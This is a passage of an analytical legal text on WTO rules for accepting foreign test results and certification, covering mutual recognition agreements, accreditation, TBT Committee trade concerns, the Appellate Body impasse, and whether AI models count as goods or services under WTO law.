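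Article 6.1 requires governments to accept foreign results "whenever possible", even from procedures that differ from their own, but only if they are "satisfied" that the foreign procedure gives an equivalent assurance. The importing government makes that judgment, and the Appellate Body never ruled on how closely a panel may review it.

The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* also recognises that governments may need to consult first, particularly about whether the foreign laboratories are competent and will remain so, and whether to accept results only from bodies that the exporting country has designated. When judging competence, the importing country must take into account a laboratory's verified compliance with international guides, "for instance through accreditation".

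The last two paragraphs of Article 6 are even weaker. Article 6.3 encourages members, when another member asks, "to be willing to enter into negotiations" on mutual recognition. It does not require them to start talks or reach an agreement. Article 6.4 encourages members to let foreign laboratories take part in their procedures without discrimination.

A complainant's best arguments under Article 6 are therefore about how a government reached its decision. A regulator that ignored a foreign laboratory's accreditation would have trouble defending itself under Article 6.1.1. Article 6.2 also requires governments to design their procedures so that they can accept foreign results "as far as practicable". If a law let only a state laboratory test kettles, with no exceptions, officials could not accept a foreign report however good it was, and the government would have to explain why a more flexible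 law was impracticable.

Governments can also accept foreign results without negotiating a treaty. The TBT Committee's indicative list of approaches includes recognising foreign results unilaterally, relying on accreditation, and accepting the supplier's own declaration of conformity (WTO, 2014).

### How Japan opened its certification system

In its 1982 complaint about metal baseball bats, the United States asked Japan to let American factories use the Japanese self-certification procedure, not to accept American safety rules.

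The Standards Code committee never investigated the complaint. At its meeting of 29 October 1982, the United States asked it to wait while the American and Japanese governments talked. The United States ended the case with a letter of 18 March 1983, which said that an exchange of letters with Japan had made an investigation unnecessary (GATT, *Request for Initiation of Dispute Settlement Procedures*, 1983).

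Eight days later, Japanese ministers approved a much wider reform. GATT's *Improvement of Japan's Standards and Certification Systems* (1983) lists 17 laws that needed changing so that foreign suppliers could apply for certification directly and receive substantially equal treatment. The Japanese parliament amended 16 of them in a single act on 18 May. According to GATT's *Amendments to the Related Laws Concerning Standards and Certification Systems* (1983), foreign manufacturers could now register under the Consumer Product Safety Law and would follow the same procedures as domestic manufacturers. The other laws covered products including gas appliances, fertilizer, medicines and cars.

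The March plan used all four kinds of acceptance. Japan would align its rules for household electrical appliances with International Electrotechnical Commission standards and approve rear spoilers on cars under standards equivalent to European ones. It would also accept foreign laboratories' test data on consumer products, and designate more foreign official laboratories whose results on food and motor vehicles it would accept.

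Japan described the reform as its own initiative, though the plan also cites requests from trading partners. The timing suggests the bat dispute contributed, but one complaint about sports equipment can hardly explain changes to fertilizer and medicine laws. The treaty probably helped mainly by giving the United States a specific legal argument in a broader campaign to open the Japanese market.

The reform also left much undone. In 1985, Japan told the committee about another comprehensive review of its standards laws (GATT, 1985). In 1991, the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan asked the government to accept American carmakers' own certification. According to the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Acceptance of U.S. automobile manufacturers' certification*, the government replied that it was responsible for vehicle safety and pollution and could not accept self-certification. More recently, EBC,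 a European business group in Japan, acknowledged progress in *Prohibitive import, testing and certification procedures* but complained that some requirements unique to Japan still force companies to test products twice.

*U.S.-Japan Trade Tension Part 2*, a 1980s paper from the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, explains this caution sympathetically. The Japanese public expected the government to take responsibility for accidents caused by inferior products, and high officials had resigned after a Boeing 747 crashed near Tokyo. An official who accepts a foreign test gives up some control over safety but may still lose his job if the product causes a fatal accident.

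### How accreditation supplies trust

A regulator in Tokyo cannot personally check every laboratory in Ohio. Accreditation lets the regulator rely on a chain of checks instead.

Acceptance of another country's test results starts with the testing laboratory, which organises its work according to an international standard, usually ISO/IEC 17025. The standard covers matters such as staff competence, calibration and the validity of test methods. A laboratory that tests kettles, for example, must be able to show that its thermometers are accurate and that its staff follow the test method.

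An accreditation body then assesses the laboratory. Many countries have one national body, such as UKAS in Britain, while the United States has several. Assessors examine records, watch staff carry out tests and return periodically. The accreditation covers only specified work, so a laboratory accredited to test the electrical safety of kettles may not be accredited to test gas heaters.

Assessors from accreditation bodies in other countries check the accreditation body itself, using another international standard, ISO/IEC 17011. A body that passes this peer evaluation can join an arrangement whose members treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. The regulator in Tokyo can then rely on an American accreditation because accreditation bodies in other countries have examined the one that granted it.

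For many years there were two such global arrangements. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran one for laboratories and inspectors, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran one mainly for certifiers. On 1 January 2026 a single organisation registered in New Zealand, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, replaced ILAC and IAF. It goes by Global ACI, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* (2026). Global ACI announced that its single arrangement would cover everything the old two had covered, that existing accreditations would carry over, and that the ILAC and IAF marks would remain valid during the transition (Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, 2026). Regional groups in Africa, the Americas, Asia, the Arab region and Europe continue to support the peer evaluations.

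These arrangements bind accreditation bodies, not governments. ILAC presented Article 6 of the TBT Agreement as recognition of its arrangement, but the treaty text mentions accreditation only as one way to verify competence and names no organisation. The 2024 committee guidelines come closer to such recognition because they name both the ILAC and IAF arrangements, as ILAC's *New TBT Committee Guidelines on Conformity Assessment* points out.

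Accreditation also leaves some risks uncovered. It shows that a laboratory can test a kettle correctly, but not that the kettle the manufacturer sent is the same as the ones it later sells. Peer evaluators may be lenient because their peers will later evaluate them. A regulator may also doubt whether a foreign accreditation body would act against a large laboratory in its own country. Governments have tried to address such doubts through agreements that give them a direct say in which foreign bodies to trust.

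### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

In the 1990s, European and American companies wanted their governments to create a transatlantic market where a product could be "approved once, and accepted everywhere", in the words of a slogan quoted by the Cato Institute. The two sides finished negotiating on 20 June 1997, and their agreement took effect in December 1998. It covered six sectors: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether electrical devices interfere with each other), electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and good manufacturing practice for medicines.

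Under the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998), the European Community and the United States would accept each other's test results and inspection reports. Article 4.3 states that this does not mean accepting each other's standards or technical regulations. An American telephone sold in Europe still had to meet European rules, but an American laboratory could show that it did.

Recognition in each sector began with a transition period for the regulators to build confidence in each other's systems. Each government then designated its competent laboratories and proposed them to a joint committee. The other side had 60 days to respond, and it could keep a laboratory off the list by contesting its competence with documented evidence.

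The rules for suspending a laboratory favoured the side that objected to it. That side had to explain its objection in writing, and the laboratory could reply. But the joint committee decided by unanimous consent, and if it could not agree within 10 days, the objecting side could have the laboratory suspended. Article 15 also let regulators withdraw an unsafe product from the market at any time and let each side choose its own level of protection.

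Even with these safeguards, only some of the sectors worked.

| Sector | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Worked |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Worked |
| Recreational boats | Worked |
| Electrical safety | Failed |
| Medical devices | Never fully operated |
| Manufacturing practice for medicines | Stalled, then worked after a revision in 2017 |

#### Where it worked

Some of the joint committee's early decisions, collected in USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions*, listed laboratories for telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility. Mistakes in these sectors usually cause interference rather than injuries. The regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, was also starting to let private bodies certify equipment in the United States, so accepting a private body in Europe was a smaller change.

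Recreational boats caused little conflict because US rules let builders certify their own boats. The main change allowed American bodies to certify boats for Europe, which required no concessions from American regulators.

#### Where regulators balked

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects American workers, was responsible for electrical safety. It requires independent laboratories to certify many kinds of electrical equipment used at work, and it approves those laboratories itself. It was unwilling to rely on European governments to choose them instead.

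American companies had little reason to push OSHA. Europe already let manufacturers declare for themselves that most electrical goods complied, so American exporters did not need the agreement. Nicolaidis and Shaffer add that American producers were used to OSHA's system and could benefit from the trouble it gave their European competitors. Laboratories that OSHA had already approved had a fairly protected market and nothing to gain from new rivals. By May 2002, the trade press reported that the EU was about to withdraw from this part of the agreement.

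The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was responsible for the other two difficult sectors. Its part of the agreement was fairly narrow. The medicines annex covered factory inspection reports, and the devices annex covered inspection reports and certain product evaluations (FDA, 1998). The FDA did not have to approve a medicine because Europe had, but it was expected to rely on inspectors it did not supervise, some of whom worked for private companies.

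Nicolaidis and Shaffer trace the failures partly to a conflict within the US government. Trade officials wanted an agreement, but the FDA and OSHA, which would have to carry it out, obstructed it where they thought it compromised their missions. European regulators had more practice at relying on each other because they had spent years ensuring both public safety and the free movement of goods within the single market.

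Consumer groups took the regulators' side. The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue, which brings together American and European groups, argued in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) that such agreements could make existing procedures harder to improve. It also said that handing regulators' duties on medical devices to private bodies in another country was unacceptable.

Under Article 15, either side could still raise its standards or recall a product, which answers part of this criticism. But if a new testing requirement shut out one side's products because its laboratories had not been recognised to do the tests, that side could suspend its own obligations in the sector. The point about accountability is harder to answer, because an American patient injured by a faulty device can complain to Congress about the FDA but has no comparable influence over a certifier in Munich.

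#### The revival of the medicines annex

In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections of medicine factories. FDA staff then began observing how European countries audited their own inspectorates. The US and the EU revised the annex in 2017, and by July 2019 the FDA had recognised, one by one, the inspectorates of every EU member state.

The FDA had gained a legal basis and been able to judge each inspectorate for itself, though the rules on factories had not become identical. That took about twenty years from the original deal, which suggests that governments cannot create trust between regulators by signing a treaty and setting a transition period.

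For medical devices, the FDA instead joined Australia, Brazil, Canada and Japan in a programme that lets several regulators use one audit of a manufacturer. The regulators jointly oversee the auditing companies.

It is hard to tell how well the FDA's cooperation with Europe works in practice. Lutter and Zorn reviewed the public record and found ample information about the agency's agreements with foreign regulators but no meaningful information about its progress in carrying them out.

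### When politics ends recognition

Switzerland had a recognition agreement with the EU from 2002 that covered about 20 product sectors. Under it, a Swiss company could have a medical device certified in Switzerland and sell it throughout the EU. A new EU regulation on medical devices took effect on 26 May 2021, but the agreement still referred to the old law, and the EU declined to update it.

Switzerland had rewritten its rules to match the new regulation, and no one had found that its certifiers or manufacturers had become less competent. The EU's reason was political. It wanted Switzerland to accept a broader treaty on how Swiss law would follow EU law and how the two sides would settle disputes. Switzerland broke off those negotiations on the same day.

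Swiss manufacturers now needed a representative inside the EU and new labels, and the EU stopped recognising Swiss certificates for medical devices. Swiss Medtech, the industry's association, estimated that the changes would cost 114 million francs initially and 75 million a year after that. The association is an interested party, but even its figures are small compared with Swiss device exports to the EU, worth about 5 billion francs a year. Large companies could pay, but small firms with few products had to decide whether the European market was still worth it.

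Recognition had been mutual, but it became one-sided because Switzerland needed it more than Europe did. Swiss hospitals depended on European devices, so Switzerland continued to accept European certificates.

Article 6 gave Switzerland little help. The EU had trusted Swiss certifiers until the day before, which would have been good evidence that it could be "satisfied" with them, but the EU could reply that no one had yet assessed them under the new regulation. Article 6.3 also did not oblige the EU to update a recognition agreement. In December 2024 the two sides finished negotiating a package of treaties that would update theirs.

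### American tests in the trade deals of 2025 and 2026

The United States has recently used the threat of tariffs to obtain promises that the 1998 negotiators did not get. In a July 2025 joint statement, Indonesia agreed to accept vehicles built to American safety and emissions standards, and to accept FDA certificates for medical devices and medicines. In a November 2025 framework, which became a signed agreement in February 2026, Argentina made a broader promise to admit American goods that meet American or international requirements without assessing them again.

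In August 2025 the EU and the United States said they intended to recognise each other's car standards. Their 1998 agreement had expressly excluded this kind of recognition, known as equivalence. Japan agreed to work towards accepting American-made passenger cars with American safety certification without further tests, which is close to what it refused in 1991.

These deals differ from Article 6 of the TBT Agreement, under which a government accepts foreign results because it is satisfied that they are reliable. In these deals, governments accepted American results as part of a bargain over tariffs, and most of them received no similar promise in return. They may well have considered American tests good enough, since the FDA is among the world's most experienced regulators, but their agreement under threat of tariffs is not evidence that they did.

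The deals could also conflict with most-favoured-nation treatment. If Japan waived its tests for a car built in Michigan but not for the same model built to the same standard in Ontario, Canada could argue that its manufacturer is "in a comparable situation" under Article 5.1.1. It could also rely on the GATT, as Ukraine did over Belarusian certificates. Japan would need to point to a difference in how reliably the two factories comply.

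Carrying out the promises will again depend on regulators. European safety authorities approve a car model before sale, whereas American manufacturers certify their own cars and the government checks afterwards. A European official asked to accept the American method might have much the same doubts as OSHA had about European laboratories.

### The cost of repeated tests and the gains from recognition

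Suppose a company sells one kettle model in six countries. Each country runs its own safety test, which costs the company $15,000 in fees, samples and paperwork, or $90,000 in total. If the other five countries accept the first report and charge $1,500 each to check it, the total falls to $22,500.

A company that sells 100,000 of these kettles saves less than 70 cents on each, while one that sells 3,000 saves $22.50 on each, and that saving may determine whether it exports at all.

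Delay can cost more than the fees. If the other five countries start their ten-week tests only after the first report is ready, and the company would have earned $2,000 a week in each country, it gives up $100,000. Some of those sales may only be postponed, but for a product with a short life, many will be lost.

Trade data broadly support the idea that recognition helps trade. In *Trade Effects of Regional Standards Liberalization*, Baller (2007) found that recognition agreements for telecommunications equipment and medical devices made countries more likely to export to each other and increased how much they traded. This fits the example, since a lower fixed cost should bring in new exporters.

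As with common standards, some of the extra trade might have happened anyway, because governments negotiate recognition with partners they already trust and trade with. The 1998 agreement also shows that not all signed agreements operate, so a study that counts signed agreements would include some that don't.

Chen and Mattoo (2008), in *Regionalism in Standards*, found that agreements on standards increased trade among the countries that joined, but not necessarily their trade with the rest of the world. Harmonization could reduce outsiders' exports, especially where it made a market's rules stricter. Recognition agreements generally promoted trade, unless they applied only to goods made in the participating countries. Those restricted agreements increased trade among members at the expense of imports from elsewhere.

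The origin condition causes the harm because it is unrelated to the quality of the test. If country B trusts a laboratory in country A, it can trust that laboratory's report on a kettle from country C. Without the condition, manufacturers in country C can also use the laboratory and may benefit from an agreement their government did not sign.

Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe a possible "contagion effect", in which companies left out of an agreement press their own governments to negotiate another one. Over time, this may reduce the harm to countries that others are willing to negotiate with. But rich countries are reluctant to sign recognition agreements with many developing countries, which the same article attributes to a lack of trust in those countries' regulatory systems.

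Accreditation is a cheaper option for countries without a recognition treaty. A laboratory in Kenya, for example, can join the global accreditation system without waiting for one. Article 6.1.1 requires foreign regulators to take that accreditation into account, but they may still refuse the laboratory's results. The Kenyan exporter must then pay for a second test or persuade its government to raise the matter at the WTO.

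## Notifications, trade concerns and the limits of enforcement

Governments seldom begin with a legal dispute when they take up an exporter's complaint about a foreign test. Lachmann (2025) reports in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* that by late 2025, WTO members had submitted more than 61,000 notifications of product rules and testing procedures and raised 886 trade concerns in the TBT Committee. They had cited the TBT Agreement in 57 disputes, only 11 of which had led to findings under it. Members had also raised all 11 in the committee as trade concerns, one of them after the dispute had begun.

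### From draft rule to trade concern

Suppose country B drafts a procedure that requires every new kettle model to pass a 12-week endurance test of its safety switch. Article 5.6 requires country B to notify other members if the test may significantly affect their trade and does not follow an international guide. Article 2.9 sets the same conditions for product rules, with international standards in place of guides. Country B decides for itself whether its draft meets these conditions, so it may never notify other members if it sees no effect on trade.

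The notification lists the products and briefly explains the aim of the procedure. Country B must send it while officials can still amend the draft, and must give the draft's full text to any member that asks. Exporters can follow notifications through ePing, a free online alert service.

Other members then get a "reasonable time" to comment in writing. The treaty gives no number of days, but the TBT Committee recommends at least 60. Country A might write that its laboratories can simulate the same wear in two weeks. Country B must discuss the comment if asked and take it into account, though it need not agree. Officials often settle such points by email or in a meeting that does not appear in the WTO's records.

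If these talks fail, country A can raise a trade concern in the TBT Committee, which normally meets three times a year. Country A's delegate explains the objection, other members can support it and country B replies. The minutes record the exchange, but the committee does not rule on who is right. Most concerns are about ordinary products. For example, the WTO (2024) list for the March 2024 meeting includes a European complaint about an Indian quality control order for cookware and utensils.

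Country B may now shorten the test, postpone it or accept reports from laboratories in country A. It may also adopt the draft unchanged, in which case country A can raise the concern again at every later meeting.

A government must promptly publish any rule it adopts and give exporters a reasonable interval to adapt. Trade ministers agreed in 2001 that a reasonable interval normally means at least six months for product rules. In *US – Clove Cigarettes*, the Appellate Body found that the United States had broken this duty by allowing only three months.

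### The urgency exception

Articles 2.10 and 5.7 let a government skip the early steps if an urgent problem of safety, health, environmental protection or national security arises or threatens to arise. If kettles of one design started catching fire, country B could impose the endurance test at once. It would still have to notify the WTO of the test immediately after adopting it, explain the urgent problem and consider comments.

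The exception for emergencies changes only the timing of the procedure, so an emergency test must still be non-discriminatory and no stricter than necessary. But comments have less effect after adoption, when officials have committed themselves to a text and companies have started paying for the tests. Nobody reviews the claim of urgency unless another member challenges it.

### Reading the committee's statistics

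WTO members submitted 5,206 TBT notifications and raised 40 new trade concerns in 2025, by the WTO's count. That is less than one new concern per hundred notifications, although some concerns deal with older measures or with measures that governments never notified. The committee discussed 79 concerns at its 100th meeting, on 10–13 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). Members had raised only 40 new concerns in all of 2025, so most of the 79 had probably been raised before.

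By mid-2012 the totals since 1995 were about 15,000 notifications and 350 concerns, so both have grown quickly. Trade barriers may not have multiplied at the same rate, because a government that starts to notify its drafts conscientiously raises the count without restricting any trade.

The share of trade concerns that involve conformity assessment is hard to measure reliably. The WTO's database labels concerns by type of measure, but one law often contains both a product rule and the test for it, so the share depends on how researchers classify mixed laws. McDaniels and Karttunen studied the testing problems that members raised between 2010 and 2014, and described conformity assessment as increasingly important in WTO discussions. Their data end before most complaints about cybersecurity.

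### Indonesia's halal law

In 2014 Indonesia passed a law requiring halal certification for products sold in the country, including food, drink, medicines and cosmetics. Companies can still sell goods made with forbidden ingredients if they say so on the label. The law falls under the TBT Agreement, not the SPS Agreement, because its purpose is religious rather than sanitary.

Exporting countries object mainly to the halal certification. A laboratory can test a biscuit for traces of pork, but it cannot determine how an animal was slaughtered or whether a factory kept its production lines separate, so inspectors have to examine the whole supply chain. Indonesia accepts foreign halal certificates only from bodies that its halal agency has recognised. An Australian meat company may therefore need a different certificate for Indonesia even if it already has one that buyers in other Muslim countries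 accept.

Exporters can cite a Codex guideline on the use of the word "halal", under which importing countries should in principle accept certificates from the exporting country's religious authorities, unless they can justify other requirements. Indonesia could reply that the guideline also leaves room for different schools of Islamic thought, and that its consumers are entitled to certificates that follow the interpretation they trust. Article 6.1 would probably support a refusal if Indonesia had examined the foreign certifiers and found real differences. It would give less support to a refusal based only on slow paperwork.

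Indonesia has applied the law in stages, starting with food and drink, which had a deadline of October 2024. That month the government gave importers until October 2026 at the latest, to allow time for recognition agreements with foreign certifiers. Small domestic producers also got two more years.

In November 2026 the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada told the TBT Committee that they had made progress on the law. The WTO counted this among three positive developments at the meeting. The three countries did not report that the matter was resolved, and mandatory certification remains the law's central requirement.

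The committee probably deserves only part of the credit. Its meetings gave exporting countries a regular chance to ask about deadlines and recognition, but Indonesia also had reason to delay because many of its own small producers were not ready. Recognition of individual certifiers depends on work between Indonesia's halal agency and its counterparts abroad, which would have been necessary even without a trade concern.

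### China's cybersecurity rules

Some of the longest-running concerns are about Chinese security rules for digital products. China's Multi-Level Protection Scheme requires operators to rank their computer systems by the damage a breach could do, with stricter requirements for higher ranks. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, also requires critical network equipment to pass a security test or certification before sale. Foreign manufacturers worry about having to repeat tests they have passed elsewhere and about how much of their designs they will have to reveal.

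The United States, the European Union and Japan have led the complaints, often with support from Australia, Canada and South Korea. Members first objected to early versions of the scheme between 2008 and 2010. Lachmann found that they raised the Cybersecurity Law 26 times and the Encryption Law 27 times between 2017 and November 2025. A related concern came up 37 times between 2011 and 2023. When three of these concerns were discussed at the June 2018 meeting, each side largely referred to its statements from the previous meeting.

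China abandoned one of three cybersecurity measures that the committee had for a time discussed together. It also narrowed some proposed regulations to government procurement and argued that this took them outside the TBT Agreement. In a trade concern about another information technology measure, the United States thanked China for a clarification but said that some problems remained. Lachmann saw no sign that China was willing to adapt on the Cybersecurity Law and the Encryption Law themselves.

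India has gone further, arguing that the agreement did not apply to some of its digital rules because their objective was national security. The United States pointed out that Article 2.2 lists national security among the legitimate objectives of a technical regulation. On this reading, which fits the text better, a government may regulate for security but must not restrict trade more than necessary.

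A government can still benefit from repeating a complaint for years. Doing so shows its exporters that it has not forgotten them, and it obliges China to keep defending the law in front of other members. It also costs much less than a dispute.

### Whether trade concerns change anything

To measure the committee's success, researchers must first decide when a concern counts as resolved. Governments seldom announce that one has been, and some WTO bodies ask more actively than others. The first two rows of the table use Lachmann's figures. The third comes from the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026) and covers a separate body that hears complaints about trade in goods generally.

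| Body | Date of count | Concerns raised | Resolved | Partly resolved | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT Committee | November 2025 | 886 | 12 | 13 | 3% |
| SPS Committee | November 2025 | 619 | 271 | 76 | 56% |
| Goods Council | October 2026 | 241 | 46 | 39 | 35% |

Most of the gap between 3% and 56% must come from reporting, because food safety officials are unlikely to be almost twenty times as accommodating as product regulators. Counting rules also affect the figures. According to the WTO's *Members welcome progress on trade concerns* (2025), the Goods Council's first report found that 97 of its concerns, nearly half, had reached at least a partial solution. A year later the figure had dropped to 85, after the secretariat began to rely only on what the complaining members reported.

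Some studies treat a trade concern as resolved if nobody raises it for two years and no dispute follows, but members can stop raising a concern for other reasons. Members stopped raising a concern about Indian technology rules, then raised it again later. The EU raised China's Data Security Law once as a separate concern and then continued the argument under its concern about the Cybersecurity Law, so the first entry would look resolved even though the disagreement continued.

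Lachmann instead read the minutes for 47 concerns about digital products, on subjects from cybersecurity to AI. Members had raised 25 of them since 2020. Most concerns from before 2015 were about procedure, such as a missing notification, while later ones were more often about the content of a measure. Discussions of more recent concerns more often consisted of repeated statements. None of the 47 appeared on the WTO's lists of resolved or partly resolved concerns, but none had led to a dispute.

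This is a small sample of unusually political cases. China, the EU or the United States took part in all but one, and many involved national security. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the committee handles concerns about ordinary products such as cookware.

Studies of trade concerns in general have been more favourable. *Addressing Tensions and Avoiding Disputes* (Holzer, 2018), for example, examines how trade concerns ease tensions and help governments avoid disputes, drawing partly on interviews with delegates and WTO staff. Interviews can uncover informal deals that the minutes omit, but people who spend their working lives in a committee may overestimate what it achieves.

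Members have raised about 15 concerns for every dispute that cites the TBT Agreement, whereas 52 of 220 concerns in the Goods Council became disputes. The small number of TBT disputes seems to support the favourable view, but governments choose what to raise and where. Many TBT concerns involve too little trade to justify a dispute, so they would not have become disputes even if the committee had done nothing. Some exporters also stop complaining because they have paid for the test or left the market.

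When a government amends its draft, foreign objections may have had little effect on the decision. Domestic companies often make the same complaints and have more influence. Research cited by Lachmann found that the trade concern raised about one prominent EU law contributed at most to secondary and technical amendments, and that the EU's own legislative process mattered most.

Other selection effects make the committee look less useful than it is. Governments resolve the easiest problems during the comment period, before anyone raises a concern, so the committee mostly sees the difficult ones. Officials may also write milder drafts to avoid a public complaint. A convincing study would compare drafts that drew objections with similar drafts that did not, and follow both to the final text.

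The WTO's dispute system was already in danger by 2020. Robert Wolfe, a Canadian trade scholar, argued in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Specific Trade Concerns* (2020) that the committees therefore needed better procedures for discussing concerns.

### Appeals with nobody to hear them

The Appellate Body is supposed to have seven members, three of whom hear each appeal. The United States blocked new appointments as terms expired. In December 2019 the number of members fell below three, and the body has been unable to hear new appeals since. Departing members finished a few appeals that were well advanced, which is why the railway and plain packaging reports appeared in 2020.

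A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal. WTO members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so the losing government has no deadline for compliance and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". The United States appealed a panel report on its tax credits in early 2026, according to *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*.

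The United States objects that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that governments never negotiated. In October 2026 it identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). On 24 November, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies. It was the group's 102nd attempt. The United States refused again, which blocked the proposal because appointments require consensus.

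The TBT cases partly support the American complaint. The clove cigarette ruling depended on the phrase "legitimate regulatory distinction", which does not appear in Article 2.1. But the Appellate Body used the phrase to give governments more room to regulate, not to add to their obligations. Without it, any rule that hurt imports more than domestic goods might count as discrimination.

Governments can use a panel report as a bargaining tool without appealing it. China and Türkiye have repeatedly asked members to delay considering a July 2026 panel report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles, most recently until 17 December. In April, the United States supported a similar delay in another case because it let the parties keep their rights while they continued talking, according to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026).

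### The interim appeal arrangement

In 2020 a group of members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its participants agree in advance that appeals in disputes between them will go to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten, whose rulings are binding. Cambodia became the 62nd participant in September 2026, bringing the arrangement's coverage to 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026).

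That percentage overstates how many disputes the MPIA can settle, because both sides of a dispute must be members. The EU, Britain, China, Japan, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Mexico are all members. The United States is not, and neither was Indonesia in October 2026, when the WTO's director-general urged it to join (Juwita, 2026, *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform*). If Australia won a panel ruling against the halal law, Indonesia could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear appeals.

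The EU or Japan could challenge China's cybersecurity laws under the MPIA, knowing that any appeal would be heard. Neither had done so by the end of 2025, so the loss of the Appellate Body cannot fully explain the lack of a challenge. Lachmann suggests that governments may hesitate to have a measure declared illegal if they might want a similar one themselves. A European government that screens Chinese telecommunications equipment for security risks has an obvious reason to be wary of such a ruling.

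### Reform talks in late 2026

WTO members promised to restore a working dispute system by the end of 2024 but missed the deadline. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) reports that an informal process produced a draft text in February 2024, shortly before the process's coordinator, a Guatemalan diplomat, reportedly lost his post. Later talks brought members closer on one subject, better access to dispute settlement for developing countries, but the blog reports no known movement on any subject since December 2024.

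A day of reform talks at a ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 produced no meaningful outcome. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a two-day meeting that October didn't produce one either. Norway's ambassador Petter Ølberg, who had led the reform talks before Yaoundé, said "Are we stuck? Yes," and added that he was not really optimistic, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026).

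Members held an information session on 27 October 2026 that covered the simple solution of making panel reports final. This would end appeals into the void but leave panels' mistakes uncorrected. Without an appeal in *EC – Hormones*, for example, the panel's stricter reading of the duty to use Codex standards would have bound the EU.

### Reasons to comply without a final ruling

In Trade β Blog's *Why a stronger WTO is needed* (2026), Wolfe argues that the duties in the TBT Agreement are more than advice, even if a losing government can block a ruling. He says observers notice breaches and overlook the much larger amount of routine compliance. Panels still work, and the WTO secretariat estimates that 72% of goods trade takes place on most-favoured-nation terms.

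That percentage is only indirect evidence about testing, since a country can charge every exporter the same tariff and still run unfair tests. The trend is also discouraging, as import measures accumulated since 2009 covered 19.7% of world imports in October 2025, up from 12.6% in 2024, according to WTO trade monitoring.

Compliance with the rules on testing probably depends more on governments' own interests than on enforcement. A regulator that publishes a draft can learn about mistakes before they become law. Adopting an international test method often costs less than developing a new one. Governments also want early warning of foreign rules that affect their exporters, and it is hard to insist on this if they don't give notice of their own. These incentives existed before the WTO's Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019, and they do not depend on appeals.

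The palm oil dispute with Indonesia gives this view some support. Because Indonesia was outside the MPIA, the EU could have blocked the panel ruling against it by appealing to the Appellate Body, which no longer functions, but it accepted the ruling. The European Parliament later voted against the amendments for domestic political reasons, and a working Appellate Body would not have prevented that vote.

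Governments have the least incentive to comply when they consider a measure politically essential. A ministry may well shorten a kettle test after another country shows that two weeks are enough, but it is much less likely to give up a security review that its leaders have spent years defending. The option of blocking a ruling also makes it easier to refuse.

Small countries probably lose the most from weaker enforcement. If another government ignores a ruling, the United States or the EU can threaten to impose its own tariffs, but Kenya has little to threaten with. Trade concerns take fewer resources to raise and are open to any member, yet Lachmann found that smaller developing countries had hardly taken part in those about digital trade.

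## Whether an AI model is a product under WTO rules

The TBT Agreement applies to "all products, including industrial and agricultural products" (Article 1.3), and Annex 1 states that "services are excluded from the coverage of this Agreement". A kettle is clearly a product, but an AI model can be a part inside a machine, a file that people copy or a program on a distant server, and the agreement may cover some of these but not others. The main alternative for those it does not cover is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which has also applied to all WTO members since 1995 and has much weaker rules on technical requirements.

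### Five cases

If a car uses an AI model to recognise pedestrians and apply the brakes, a law on how reliably the model must recognise them sets a characteristic of the car, so it can be a technical regulation. The same applies to a hospital scanner that uses AI to find tumours. Sekine, in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, considers it uncontroversial that the rules on goods apply to such machines. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, links its requirements for them to existing product laws. AI counts as high-risk if it performs a safety function in a lift, toy or medical device and those laws already require an independent assessment of the product.

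The WTO Appellate Body's ruling in *Canada – Periodicals* (1997) supports this view. Canada had taxed the advertising in certain magazines and argued that the tax concerned advertising services. The Appellate Body found that a magazine's articles and advertisements may have features of services, but together they form a physical product.

Software on a disk is probably a good, because the disk crosses the border and customs officials can inspect it. Officials have long had trouble deciding what such a disk is worth, and in 1984 a GATT committee allowed them to value it without counting the software. A hard drive holding an AI model would presumably be a good too.

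A developer can also let customers abroad download the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. Customers can then run the model on their own computers, just as if it had arrived on a disk. But no physical object has crossed the border, and lawyers disagree about whether the download counts as a good.

Many people use AI only over the internet. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and a customer in another country sends a question and receives an answer. This fits one of the four kinds of trade in the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (1995), supply "from the territory of one Member into the territory of any other Member". Whether the AI is a good or a service is less clear if the customer also buys a device. Sekine gives the example of AI navigation for drivers, which a company can sell as a phone app or in a dedicated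 device, and finds no settled answer on which treaty governs it.

Finally, a company may train a model and use it only for its own research. No goods cross a border and no customer receives a service, so neither treaty obviously applies to the model itself.

### Whether a download is a good or a service

The best argument for treating downloaded weights as a good is that a customer who downloads them gets the same thing as one who buys them on a disk. Both have a copy that they can store, use without further contact with the developer and, if the licence allows, pass on. If only the disk counted as a product, a government could escape the TBT Agreement's limits on testing by requiring sellers to deliver online.

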